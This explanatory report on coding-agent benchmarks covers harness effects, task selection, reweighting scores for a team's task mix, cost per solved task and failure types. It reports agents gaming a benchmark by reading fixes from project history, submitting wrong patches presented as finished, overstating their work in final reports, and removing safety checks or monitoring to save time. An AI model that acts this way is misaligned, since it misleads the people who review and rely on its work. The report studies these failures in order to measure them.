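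The makers' higher scores may come from the harness rather than exaggeration. CAIS also ran three GPT-5.4 models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The smallest, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 37.4% in Terminus-2 and 52.1% in Codex. OpenAI had reported 52.4%, so the harness accounts for almost the whole gap. GPT-5.4 itself rose from 50.5% to 54.7% in Codex, still 3 points below OpenAI's figure. CAIS found that OpenAI's models consistently did better in Codex, by as much as 25 points for GPT-5, while the Claude models' scores in Terminus-2 roughly matched or exceeded those Anthropic reported. Training may be the reason. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records of one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another.

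Scale's board is not fully standardised either. According to its footnotes, the top five entries ran in mini-SWE-agent and the rest in a different harness. Some entries had a limit of 50 turns (rounds of the model acting and seeing the result) and a cap on cost, while others had 250 turns and no cap. The same page lists GPT-5 at 23.3% in the text and 41.8% in the table.

The harness also affected how easily an agent could cheat on this benchmark by reading the fix in a project's history. According to Morph, the older SWE-agent harness hid the history folder when it listed files, but mini-SWE-agent did not. When a user tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks, the agent exploited the history 21% of the time. The maintainers of mini-SWE-agent fixed the problem in March 2026, but Scale has not published which version produced the top five rows of its leaderboard.

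Launch announcements mix all of these sources. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model in the first week of September 2026, and Marie (2026) traced where the numbers in their comparison tables came from in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Google and Meta took many of their rivals' scores from public boards or from the rivals' own announcements. Marie accepts reusing a score if the conditions match, but a new model often gets a fresh run with the latest harness and the highest effort while its competitors appear with older results. On AutomationBench, another agent benchmark, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model, so the conditions plainly didn't match.

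### A score that two models produced

Sometimes a leaderboard row describes more than one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that can stop it mid-task and hand the work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this happened in 20.9% of attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) attributes the small gap largely to the handovers.

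By Anthropic's own figures, Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the fallback, scored 88.0%, 5.3 points ahead of Opus 4.8. If the handovers had replaced a random fifth of Mythos 5's attempts with typical Opus 4.8 attempts, the score would have been about 86.9%. Fable 5 scored 2.6 points below that. The safeguards may have intervened mostly on tasks where Opus 4.8 is weak, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to finish work that Fable 5 had begun. Luck could also explain much of the gap, since two testers' runs of GPT-5.5 differed by 2 points.

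How much the fallback lowers a score depends on the work. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, so a team with ordinary repository tasks would hardly notice the fallback.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded a handover only in its logs, while the API that most testers used returned a refusal and no answer. Outside testers had to decide whether to retry the task on Opus 4.8 or score it as a failure. Some aimed for a "pure" measure of Fable 5, and others for a "practical" one that included refusals and handovers. The pure score is better for studying what the model can do, but the practical score better reflects what customers get.

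### When the whole configuration is what a team wants to know about

A developer who uses Claude Code or Codex uses the model through a harness, so a score for the combination is closer to what the developer will experience than a score for the model alone. Gorinova and colleagues, who work at Tessl, a company that builds tools for coding agents, argue that benchmarks should measure the whole system. They want leaderboards to require each entrant to state the model, harness version, environment and dataset version, and to include at least one test that changes something other than the model.

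Some boards use one harness for every model. The SWE-bench team runs such a board, called Bash Only, with its own small agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed its results because the model makers had not reported them themselves. A team choosing a model for an agent it is building can use these results, provided that its own harness is similarly simple. CAIS's results suggest that a command-line harness would make OpenAI's models look worse than they will be for a team using Codex.

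A combined score is only useful if the team will use the same model and harness. ForgeCode's 79.8% with Opus 4.6 is little help to a team that will run the model in Claude Code, where it scored 58.0%. Even if the combination matches, it may soon change. Popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to a count that Liu and Han cite, and vendors also remove models from them. GPT-5.4 is still second on Scale's board, but OpenAI removed it from Codex on August 31, 2026.

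## Which tasks the average is taken over

A leaderboard score is an average over the benchmark's tasks, so a team that runs the same model in the same harness can still get different results on its own tasks. The fourth premise is that the benchmark's tasks resemble the team's. A mismatch can reverse a ranking only when the models have different strengths. If one is better at fixing bugs and the other at restructuring code, which ranks first depends on the mix of tasks.

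### How a code change becomes a benchmark task

Benchmark builders need tasks that a program can grade, and most code changes don't qualify. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept the 2,294 that met its rules on merging, written issues and tests.

In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) applied similar rules to 29.5 million pull requests. They built their collection to train agents rather than rank them, but they counted how many pull requests remained after each step.

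| Requirement | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 |
| Changes the project's tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also refers to a written issue | 805,598 |
| Project has enough users and closed issues | 583,809 |
| Project installs, and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 |
| Issue text is clear | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

About one in 920 pull requests remains after filtering. Some were removed for reasons that have little to do with the kind of work they involve. The steepest drop, from 583,809 to 41,349, happened largely because an AI agent had one attempt to install each project and succeeded with about a fifth of them. The other rules favour particular kinds of work.

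The requirement for tests removes seven pull requests in ten. It excludes most documentation and configuration work, and is especially likely to exclude refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. A pure refactoring gives the same test results before and after, so no test can go from failing to passing. In SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, according to figures that Brand and Denain cite.

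Nine in ten of the pull requests that change tests refer to no written issue. Engineers often agree on a change in conversation, or notice the need for it while doing something else, and benchmarks that require a written issue leave that work out. SWE-Bench Pro can include it because people wrote each task description from the commits, the pull request and any issue.

A task must also be a single change that a grader can separate from everything around it. *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026) limits the size of a change, which excludes release engineering and architectural migrations, according to its appendix. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) excludes automated dependency updates and any pull request that refers to several issues. Badertdinov and colleagues need each project to run inside one container, a self-contained software environment, so they can't include systems that depend on several services, outside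 databases or message queues. All of these rules would exclude an engineer's month-long project to move a payment service to a new database.

Builders then remove tasks that seem unfair or too easy. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. The developers had marked 38.3% as underspecified. The screening made the benchmark fairer, but as Brand and Denain point out, it also removed issues that an engineer could have solved with more context. OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could, yet the developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes. Those estimates may be low, since engineers timed by METR on four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes needed between 8 and 84 minutes.

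Scale Labs excluded changes of ten lines or fewer from SWE-Bench Pro, having counted 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that need only one or two lines. Terminal-Bench's maintainers also removed tasks that had become too easy to distinguish between the latest models. But a team's own work still includes many easy tasks, which reduce the lead one model has over another. If both models pass the easier half of a team's tasks, a ten-point lead on the harder half is a five-point lead over the whole workload.

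Finally, most of the code is public and well known. Django supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified, and five projects supply over 80%. A high score there mostly shows that a model can make small repairs to mature Python libraries that it probably saw in training. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an opinion piece by a developer advocate, lists what such tasks leave out, including a company's own libraries, its coding conventions and the instruction files it writes for agents.

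Scale's results suggest that the choice of tasks can change which model ranks higher. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on Scale's public tasks and GPT-5 scored 41.8%. On the 276 tasks from startups' private code, GPT-5 scored 15.7% and Sonnet 4 scored 9.1%. How far the scores fell is uncertain because Scale reported two conflicting scores for GPT-5 on the public tasks. But GPT-5's 6.6-point lead on private code is slightly more than the 5.5 points that chance could explain.

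### What developers ask agents to do

These rules produce benchmarks that consist almost entirely of fixes and features. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compares SWE-Bench Pro with 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains programming tools. JetBrains employs the authors. The same language model sorted about 14,000 user messages and the benchmark's tasks into 16 types.

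New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro (54.7% and 39.1%), but only 44.8% of the engineers' messages (18.9% and 25.9%). In the other messages, engineers ask how the project's code works, ask general programming questions, plan a change, request a review or a refactoring, or tell the agent to run something.

It is unclear which sessions the 44.8% covers. Slinko and colleagues focus on the 33% of sessions with at least three user messages (50.9% have only one), but they give the figure just before narrowing the analysis to these. The longer sessions contain roughly 10,000 of the 14,000 messages. Even if the 44.8% describes only those messages, and every message in the shorter sessions asked for a fix or a feature, the share over all messages would be about 60%, still far below 93.8%.

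However, counting messages exaggerates the mismatch. An engineer who asks for a plan, then the feature, then a review has sent three messages of different types to get one feature built. A question may also take the agent seconds and a feature an hour, so fixes and features could still take up most of its time. The labels are also rough. When three language models classified the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of labels on average, and nobody has checked the labels against human ones.

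JetBrains' mix is also no substitute for a team's own. Slinko and colleagues ran the same classifier on three public collections of sessions and found a different mix in each. In one, people mostly sent short messages telling the agent to run things. In another, the most common requests were to run things and to plan. The researchers conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone, and that a benchmark's builders should say whose work it represents. Some companies, including Meta and the code editor Cursor, have built benchmarks from their own users' sessions.

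Real users also tend to explain what they want gradually, whereas a benchmark task includes the whole description at once. Slinko and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by splitting each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three successive messages, without dropping any requirement. Four models spent about twice as much on the split tasks, but some pass rates rose and others fell, mostly by no more than they vary between identical runs. Sending the same information in pieces did not reliably make the agents worse, but the experiment did not test the effect of leaving information out.

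### How much a request tells the agent

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions, with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. A bug report can contain the failure, the behaviour the user wants instead, steps to reproduce the problem and details of the user's system. In 88% of the real requests, people gave only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. An invented example is "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that bare.

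Kim and colleagues then measured how much the missing information lowers performance. They took 381 tasks whose descriptions contained every kind of information, removed information to match the real requests, and reworded the descriptions in a casual style. They kept the hidden tests the same. Seven models attempted each version three times in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Original descriptions | Realistic requests |
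|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% (1st) | 45.9% (1st) |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% (2nd) | 43.5% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% (3rd) | 41.6% (4th) |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% (4th) | 44.0% (2nd) |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% (5th) | 40.7% (5th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% (6th) | 36.7% (6th) |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% (7th) | 30.1% (7th) |

Every model scored lower, by 6.4 points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. The ranking stayed mostly the same, except that MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing models that had been at most one point ahead of it. Kim and colleagues report that MiMo V2.5 Pro gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3, but the averages in their results table imply a gain of only 1.5 points.

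In further tests on four of the models, casual wording made no significant difference. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, system details and extras together lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, and removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0. For features, the user's reason for wanting the feature accounted for 3.4 points on average.

Some of the loss probably comes from the grading rather than worse work. Given only a report that the server crashes on empty input, one agent might return an empty result and another might show a clear error message. Many users would accept either, but the hidden tests pass only the behaviour the original programmer chose, which the shortened request no longer mentions. A real user could also answer a question or correct the agent, which this experiment didn't allow. None of the seven models was among the strongest available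 in August 2026, so the size of the effect on today's leaders is unknown.

The fairest way to use strict hidden tests is to tell the agent everything they check. SWE-Bench Pro does this by giving the agent a written list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. But each addition makes the task less like a real request, so a benchmark can't easily have both fair tests and realistic requests unless its grader accepts several outcomes.

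### Different work under the same label

Looking only at scores on bug fixes, or only at scores on features, may not correct for the mix of tasks, because those labels are too broad. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) show this in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*. They wanted to test how well agents build features, but found that the word meant different things in the available benchmarks, so they measured the differences across 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks.

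Three feature benchmarks give an agent different tasks. FEA-Bench uses pull requests that add new functions or classes, and gives the agent their names and descriptions. FeatBench uses pull requests that only modify existing functions, and gives no such hints. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code from a project and has the agent restore the lost functionality.

Shayanfar and colleagues describe each reference solution by three measures:

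- *Spread* is the share of the project's folders that the change reaches.
- *Novelty* is the number of added lines divided by all added and deleted lines. A change that adds 30 lines and deletes 10 has a novelty of 0.75.
- *Centrality* combines how many other parts of the project are connected to the changed code, how often recent commits touched the same files, and how large and complex the changed functions are.

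Every pair of benchmarks differs on at least two of these measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differ on all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes from GitHub issues. Almost every FeatureBench task has a novelty close to 1, because restoring deleted code means adding lines.

The differences may be small, since the statistical procedure counts anything above a fifth of a standard deviation. All the tasks are also in Python. But the differences are related to success. Shayanfar and colleagues ran six combinations of model and harness on every task, and for all six, the solved tasks tended to involve fewer folders and less connected code than the unsolved ones. A pass rate for "bug fixes" on small, isolated changes will therefore overstate how well a model fixes bugs in code that much of the project depends on. Because the pattern was similar for all six, such a mismatch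 may change scores more than rankings. Shayanfar and colleagues did not test whether it changes rankings, though they cite an experiment in which gains on one coding benchmark carried over only partly to others.

### Recalculating a score for a team's mix

When a board publishes pass rates by type of task, a team can replace the benchmark's mix with its own. The score for the team is

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … ,

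where *w* is the share of the team's tasks that belong to a type, *p* is the model's pass rate on that type, and the shares add up to 1. An ordinary leaderboard score is the same sum with the benchmark's shares.

Take two invented models. Model A passes 80% of fixes and 50% of refactorings, and model B passes 72% and 65%.

| | Fixes | Refactorings | Score with 80% fixes | Score with 40% fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
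| Model A | 80% | 50% | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Model B | 72% | 65% | 70.6% | 67.8% |

Model A scores 80 on fixes and 50 on refactorings, while model B scores 72 and 65. On a benchmark with 80% fixes and 20% refactorings, A averages 74.0 and leads by 3.4 points. For a team whose work is 40% fixes and 60% refactorings, B leads by 5.8 points. If *w* is the share of fixes, A's lead in points is 8*w* − 15(1 − *w*), or 23*w* − 15. A is therefore the better choice when fixes make up more than 15/23 of the work, about 65%, and B is better below that share.

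Huang uses this break-even point to measure how fragile a lead is. The sign-flip radius is the smallest change in the shares that removes the lead, calculated by adding up the absolute changes in every share. In the example, fixes must fall from 80% to 65.2% and refactorings must rise from 20% to 34.8%, so the radius is 0.148 + 0.148, or about 0.30. This sum counts the moved share twice, as a decrease and as an increase, so a radius of 0.30 means moving about 15% of the tasks. For the team with 40% fixes, B's lead has a radius of about 0.50.

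A team can use the radius to judge how precisely it needs to know its own mix. If it estimates that 80% of its tasks are fixes, A still wins if that estimate is off by ten points, but may not if it is off by twenty. With more than two task types, the radius measures the worst-case shift, from the types where the leader is furthest ahead to the type where it is furthest behind. Most other shifts of the same size would reduce its lead by less.

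If A leads on every task type, it leads under any mix of them, and the radius is infinite. This is a good reason to doubt Microsoft's claim that a score carries no information about work the benchmark didn't test. A model that leads on fixes, features and refactorings in many projects is probably a better choice for new work than one that trails on all of them. Microsoft's own advice to use benchmarks to rule out weak models depends on scores carrying some information about untested work.

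The formula needs a reliable pass rate for every task type, and benchmarks often have too few tasks to provide one. SWE-bench Verified has about 20 refactorings, so the margin of error on a gap between 65% and 50% would be about 30 points, twice the gap. SWE-Bench Pro has hardly any planning or code review tasks, so it gives no usable pass rate for them. Huang labels a comparison "unsupported" when the target mix includes a task type that one of the systems never attempted.

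### Reweighting a real leaderboard

Huang's comparison of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, which left 39 of the 45 pairs unresolved, used this kind of reweighting, treating the 12 projects as the types and weighting them equally. The score gap changed by at least two points in 31 of the 45 pairs and by at least five points in seven. Across all 134 entries on the leaderboard, the largest change in a score was 12.0 points.

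Some pairs of entries also changed order. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus leads TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code by 79.2% to 78.8% on the ordinary score but trails it by 76.8% to 78.0% when every project counts equally. The 95% ranges for the reweighted scores are 69.0% to 83.3% for Live-SWE-agent and 69.4% to 84.6% for TRAE, so the data aren't precise enough to determine which entry is better under either weighting.

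Once Huang allowed for uncertainty, reweighting reversed at most one of the 45 pairs. Huang classed that pair as dependent on the mix, but it may not have reversed, because the label also covers pairs whose gap moves by more than two points without changing sign.

Much of the uncertainty comes from weighting the projects equally. The five smallest projects supply about 40 tasks, or 8% of the total, but carry 42% of the reweighted score, which makes the reweighted ranges about twice as wide as the ordinary ones. So the 39 unresolved pairs are not evidence that the order would hold on a different mix of tasks. All 12 projects are public Python code, and no reweighting of them can represent a company's private Java service.

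Huang also reweighted two leaderboards for other kinds of agent work. The leader kept first place on both, although scores on one, a test of answering questions from data, moved by up to 9.2 points.

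## What equal pass rates hide about failures and cost

In August 2026, Plantenberg and Damonte's *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* reported a tie on one of JetBrains' private benchmarks, where Gemini 3.5 Flash solved exactly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.7. Both models ran in JetBrains' coding agent, Junie. Opus took an average of 184 steps per run and cost $2.79. Gemini took 271 steps and cost $1.24.

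A leaderboard of pass rates would rank these two models equally, although one costs more than twice as much to run. It would also score every failure as zero, whether the agent crashed or submitted a convincing fix that doesn't work. These omissions contradict the fifth premise, that a score contains what a team needs to know about how a system fails and what it costs.

### Cost per solved task

A team pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so cost per run can mislead when models solve different numbers of tasks. The cost per solved task is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of tasks solved, or *c*/*p* if a run costs *c* on average and the pass rate is *p*.

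In the JetBrains tie, *p* is the same for both models, so a task solved by Opus cost 2.25 times as much as one solved by Gemini. Gemini was cheaper even though it took 47% more steps, because each of its steps cost less than a third as much as one of Opus's.

JetBrains also ran four models on the same 522 tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% of them. Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, solved 38.9% at 3% of GPT-5.5's cost per run, or about 4% of its cost per solved task. A team with a reliable automatic check could give every task to Qwen first and send only the failures to GPT-5.5. Without such a check, people have to find Qwen's extra failures, and these cost figures don't include their time.

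Failed runs can account for most of the bill. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) follows one harness through 35 releases and reports an average of 698,000 tokens for an unsolved task and 259,000 for a solved one. If half of the tasks fail, the harness uses about 960,000 tokens per solved task, 3.7 times the average for successful runs alone. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that 12.4% of the computing went into 55 tasks that none of the agents solved.

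The harness can change the cost of running a model far more than its pass rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. One of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, passed 48% of the tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenHands and OpenCode. It used 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose, 841,000 in OpenHands and 1.15 million in OpenCode. The difference in cost is probably smaller than this fortyfold difference in tokens, because the harnesses report usage differently and the OpenHands and OpenCode totals include cached tokens, which providers usually sell at a discount.

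The same effect appears in dollar costs, though it is milder. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), Kimi K3 solved 49.7% of tasks in OpenCode at less than the study's average of $1.59 per task. It did about as well in Claude Code but cost more than the average. A short trial may not predict the bill, because cost varies widely between tasks and between repeated runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive tasks also varied the most in cost from run to run.

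For many teams, though, running the model costs little compared with an engineer's time. At $100 an hour, the $1.55 difference between an Opus run and a Gemini run pays for less than a minute of that time, so a difference in how the two models fail can easily cost more than the cheaper run saves.

### Failures sorted by what they cost

The failures below run roughly from the cheapest for a team to the most expensive.

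| Failure | What the team receives | When the team finds out |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, or a crash | Nothing, or an error | Immediately |
| Incomplete fix | Code that handles some cases | When someone tries a case it misses |
| Fix in the wrong place | Code that leaves the cause untouched | When the problem comes back |
| Breakage elsewhere | A fix and a new bug | When a test or a user reaches the broken feature |
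| Silent failure | A wrong result presented as finished | Possibly after release |

These categories overlap. An incomplete fix is also a silent failure if the agent presents it as complete and no test exposes the gap. The harm depends heavily on how long the mistake stays hidden, so an incomplete fix that the agent describes as incomplete may be less harmful than a crash, because someone can build on it.

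Some failed attempts also come close to succeeding. Plantenberg and Damonte examined 216 tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had failed, and a language-model judge found that each model had at least partly identified the cause of the problem in more than 85% of them. In one task, both models recognised that a text was too long for a token limit, but they cut it short instead of splitting it into chunks as the task required.

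### Wrong patches that look finished

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) measured silent failure by comparing how often agents submit a patch with how often the patch passes. Four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times in mini-SWE-agent. Mehta counts a task as a silent failure if the model submitted a patch in all five runs and none of the patches passed.

| Model | Runs that submit a patch | Runs that pass | Submitted patches that pass | Silent failures, of 50 tasks | Cost per solved task |
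|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% | 7 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 72% | 4 | $7.15 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% | 19 | $1.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% | 33 | $1.89 |

The fourth column is the pass rate divided by the submission rate, and the last is Mehta's cost per run divided by the pass rate. Llama 4 has the most silent failures, but it fails so often that this adds little to what its pass rate already shows. Comparing GPT-5 with Gemini is more useful because their pass rates are close and the margins of error overlap. GPT-5 submitted a wrong patch in 56% of its runs, and Gemini in about 20%. Gemini's other failures were mostly runs that ended without a patch. A team that ran each model once per task would therefore receive nearly three times as many wrong patches from GPT-5, although each task GPT-5 solved cost a fifth as much as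 each one Gemini solved.

In the task astropy-13236, the library silently converts a certain kind of array when a user adds it to a table, and the human fix removes the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning in all five runs, and GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs. On matplotlib-25311, by contrast, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit and never submitted anything. Those runs wasted money but left no patch that an engineer could mistake for a fix.

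A team can't reliably catch silent failures by running the agent again and comparing the answers. The wrong patches for a task resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did, so agreement between runs may only mean that the model misread the request the same way each time. Prompting GPT-5 to write a failing test before editing the code helped little, reducing its silent failures from 19 tasks to 16 and leaving its pass rate at 44%.

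Some of the code counted as failing may be correct. Every model failed eight of the 50 tasks on every run, and Mehta attributes this to issue descriptions whose obvious interpretation is wrong. Hidden tests that require details missing from the description would produce the same pattern, and audits have found many such tests in SWE-bench Verified. The sample is also small, and all the runs used one simple harness.

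Ordinary bug-fixing benchmarks can't measure whether an agent leaves correct code alone, because every task in them has something to fix. In another experiment, Mehta tested this on ten tasks by applying the reference solution in advance and then giving the agents the original bug report. The agents should have changed nothing, but every model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. A team with a backlog of old bug reports, some already resolved, could receive many needless changes from agents that score well.

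### Broken features, useless changes and endless loops

Models with similar scores can differ in how often they fail silently. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) measured how often agents break existing features. Seven agents attempted 199 tasks in Scorch, a framework for numerical computing. Nearly all the tasks were to add new features. An attempt passed if the project's existing tests and the agent's own new tests all passed.

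Codex 5.3 (the model GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's harness) passed 36.2% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 passed 31.7%, a gap that chance could explain. But Codex 5.3 broke something in 44.1% of its failures, and Gemini in 65.4%. That works out to about 56 of Codex 5.3's 199 attempts and about 89 of Gemini's, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

An agent's own tests often miss existing behaviour that it breaks. In 19 of the failures of Codex 5.5, the second-best agent, all the tests it wrote passed but an existing test failed. Scorch's unusually thorough randomised tests caught the breakage. A project with less thorough tests would have accepted some of the same changes, and the failures could have gone unnoticed.

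The rates may overstate what a team would see in practice, because the task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite. In normal use, an agent could run the tests, notice the breakage and try again.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the agents' changes neither helped nor harmed. The researchers inserted known causes of slowness into seven applications, each made of several cooperating services, and asked agents to make them faster. Each of three models, in each of three harnesses, attempted 65 tasks three times, for 1,755 runs. The score was the share of the lost speed that the agent recovered.

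Of the 982 runs that scored zero, 48.7% had produced working code that obeyed the rules but made the application no faster. In one, an agent running DeepSeek merged seven network calls into one and passed the correctness tests in under nine minutes, but the application stayed as slow as before. The real cause was a lock that made every request wait its turn. The agent had looked at the lock and decided that the operations behind it were "cheap".

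GLM-5.2 averaged 40.2 points and Qwen3.7-Max 36.8, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they failed in different ways. Two-thirds of GLM's zero scores came from harmless changes that did not improve speed. Qwen more often broke the rules, such as by removing checks or monitoring to save time. Removing a safety check could cause an incident months later, while a useless change only wastes a reviewer's time.

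In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three open models in six harnesses on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which gave 600 attempts per model and 1,100 failures across all three. Each failure received one of five labels.

| How the attempt failed | Qwen3-Coder-Next (261 passes) | GLM-4.7-Flash (244 passes) | Devstral Small (195 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, stalled or ran out of budget | 57% | 30% | 21% |
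| Broke down in the exchange between model and harness | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| Changed none of the files in the reference solution | 6% | 9% | 19% |
| Claimed success without adequate checks | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | 27% | 36% | 35% |

The top-scoring model, Qwen, most often failed without finishing an attempt. The last three rows cover finished but wrong patches, of which Qwen produced about 130 in 600 attempts, GLM 202 and Devstral 300. Qwen leads GLM by less than three percentage points, but a team using Qwen would have had about a third fewer wrong patches to catch.

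Qwen's loops used many tokens, however. Counting failed runs, it used 19.8 million tokens per solved task, compared with 6.0 million for GLM. A team short of reviewers might prefer Qwen, while a team with good automatic tests and a limited computing budget might prefer GLM.

### Reports that claim too much

Engineers often read an agent's final report before its code, and sometimes instead of it. Heiner and colleagues describe a sudo L7 task that Claude Opus 5.5 failed solely because of its report. The task was to make the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. Opus repaired more of the data than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but its report opened with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" even though known problems remained. Sonnet described the one bug it had fixed, the checks it had added to expose the remaining problems, and what it couldn't repair without the actual data.

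A hidden-test benchmark would not score either report and might rank Opus higher, since it did more of the work. But Sonnet's partial repair could be safer for a team about to train a fraud detector on the data, because the team would know that the labels still needed attention.

False claims are common in ordinary use too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, the public collection of real sessions, against the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). These claims include mistakes such as a miscounted list, so 37% is not the share of work that was wrong.

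In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its changes to the wrong copy of the project, an error the tests did not check for.

Agents' reports of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with the record of their actions. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 that described partial completion or failure. A team can therefore believe an agent that says it failed and use the time saved to check agents that say they succeeded.

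Another model can do part of that checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

### What the difference costs in hours

As an invented example, suppose models A and B each fail 30 of a team's 100 tasks. Six of A's failures are silent, compared with 24 of B's. A visible failure takes an engineer 10 minutes to read the error and send the task back. A silent failure takes 3 hours because someone has to notice the symptom, trace it to the change and repair whatever depends on it.

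| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 70 | 70 |
| Visible failures | 24 | 6 |
| Silent failures | 6 | 24 |
| Time on visible failures | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Time on silent failures | 18 hours | 72 hours |
| Total clean-up | 22 hours | 73 hours |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard, but B's failures take the team 51 more hours to clean up. If four-fifths of B's failures remained silent, B would have to cut its failures to nine to match A's clean-up time. It would then pass 91% of tasks, 21 points more than A. Leads that large are rare near the top of a leaderboard, so the proportion of silent failures matters more to this team than any realistic difference in rank.

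The conclusion depends on the 3 hours used for each silent failure. Yang and colleagues found that after users challenged a false claim, the agents' recorded work on the problem took 12.7 minutes on average, with a median of 5.6. If each silent failure takes 12.7 minutes instead, the clean-up takes 5.3 hours for A and 6.1 for B, and the difference almost disappears.

That figure is too low for a silent failure that nobody notices until after the session. It covers only mistakes that users caught while the agent was still working, and it leaves out the time between the agent's output and the user's next message, including any time the user spent investigating. It still shows that most of the 3 hours comes from finding the mistake late. A team with strong tests and prompt reviews can tolerate a model like B far more easily than a team that merges whatever looks finished.

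### How far to trust a failure profile

Studies divide up failures differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 600 failed runs from each of three models into six main categories. One category combines incomplete fixes with damage to other features, which TensorBench counts separately. That category accounts for 42% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's failures and 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4's, but readers can't tell from these figures which model is more likely to break working code.

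The order of the categories also matters, because Zhao and colleagues gave each run the first label that fitted, starting with breakdowns and loops. A run that edited the wrong file and then got stuck in a loop counts only as a loop. Their test for a fix in the wrong place is also crude. It checks whether the patch shares any file with the reference solution, but a sound fix can sometimes go in a different file.

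Language models often assign the failure labels. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge in *SWE-Compass* and one of the three models it judged. Zhao and colleagues used two Claude models as reviewers, and the two gave the same label to 784 of 1,100 failures (71%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.60. Claude settled the disputed cases in a third reading. With that much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two models' shares of "incomplete fixes" is weak evidence of a real difference, but the gap in loops, 57% for Qwen and 30% for GLM, is probably too large to come from labelling errors alone.

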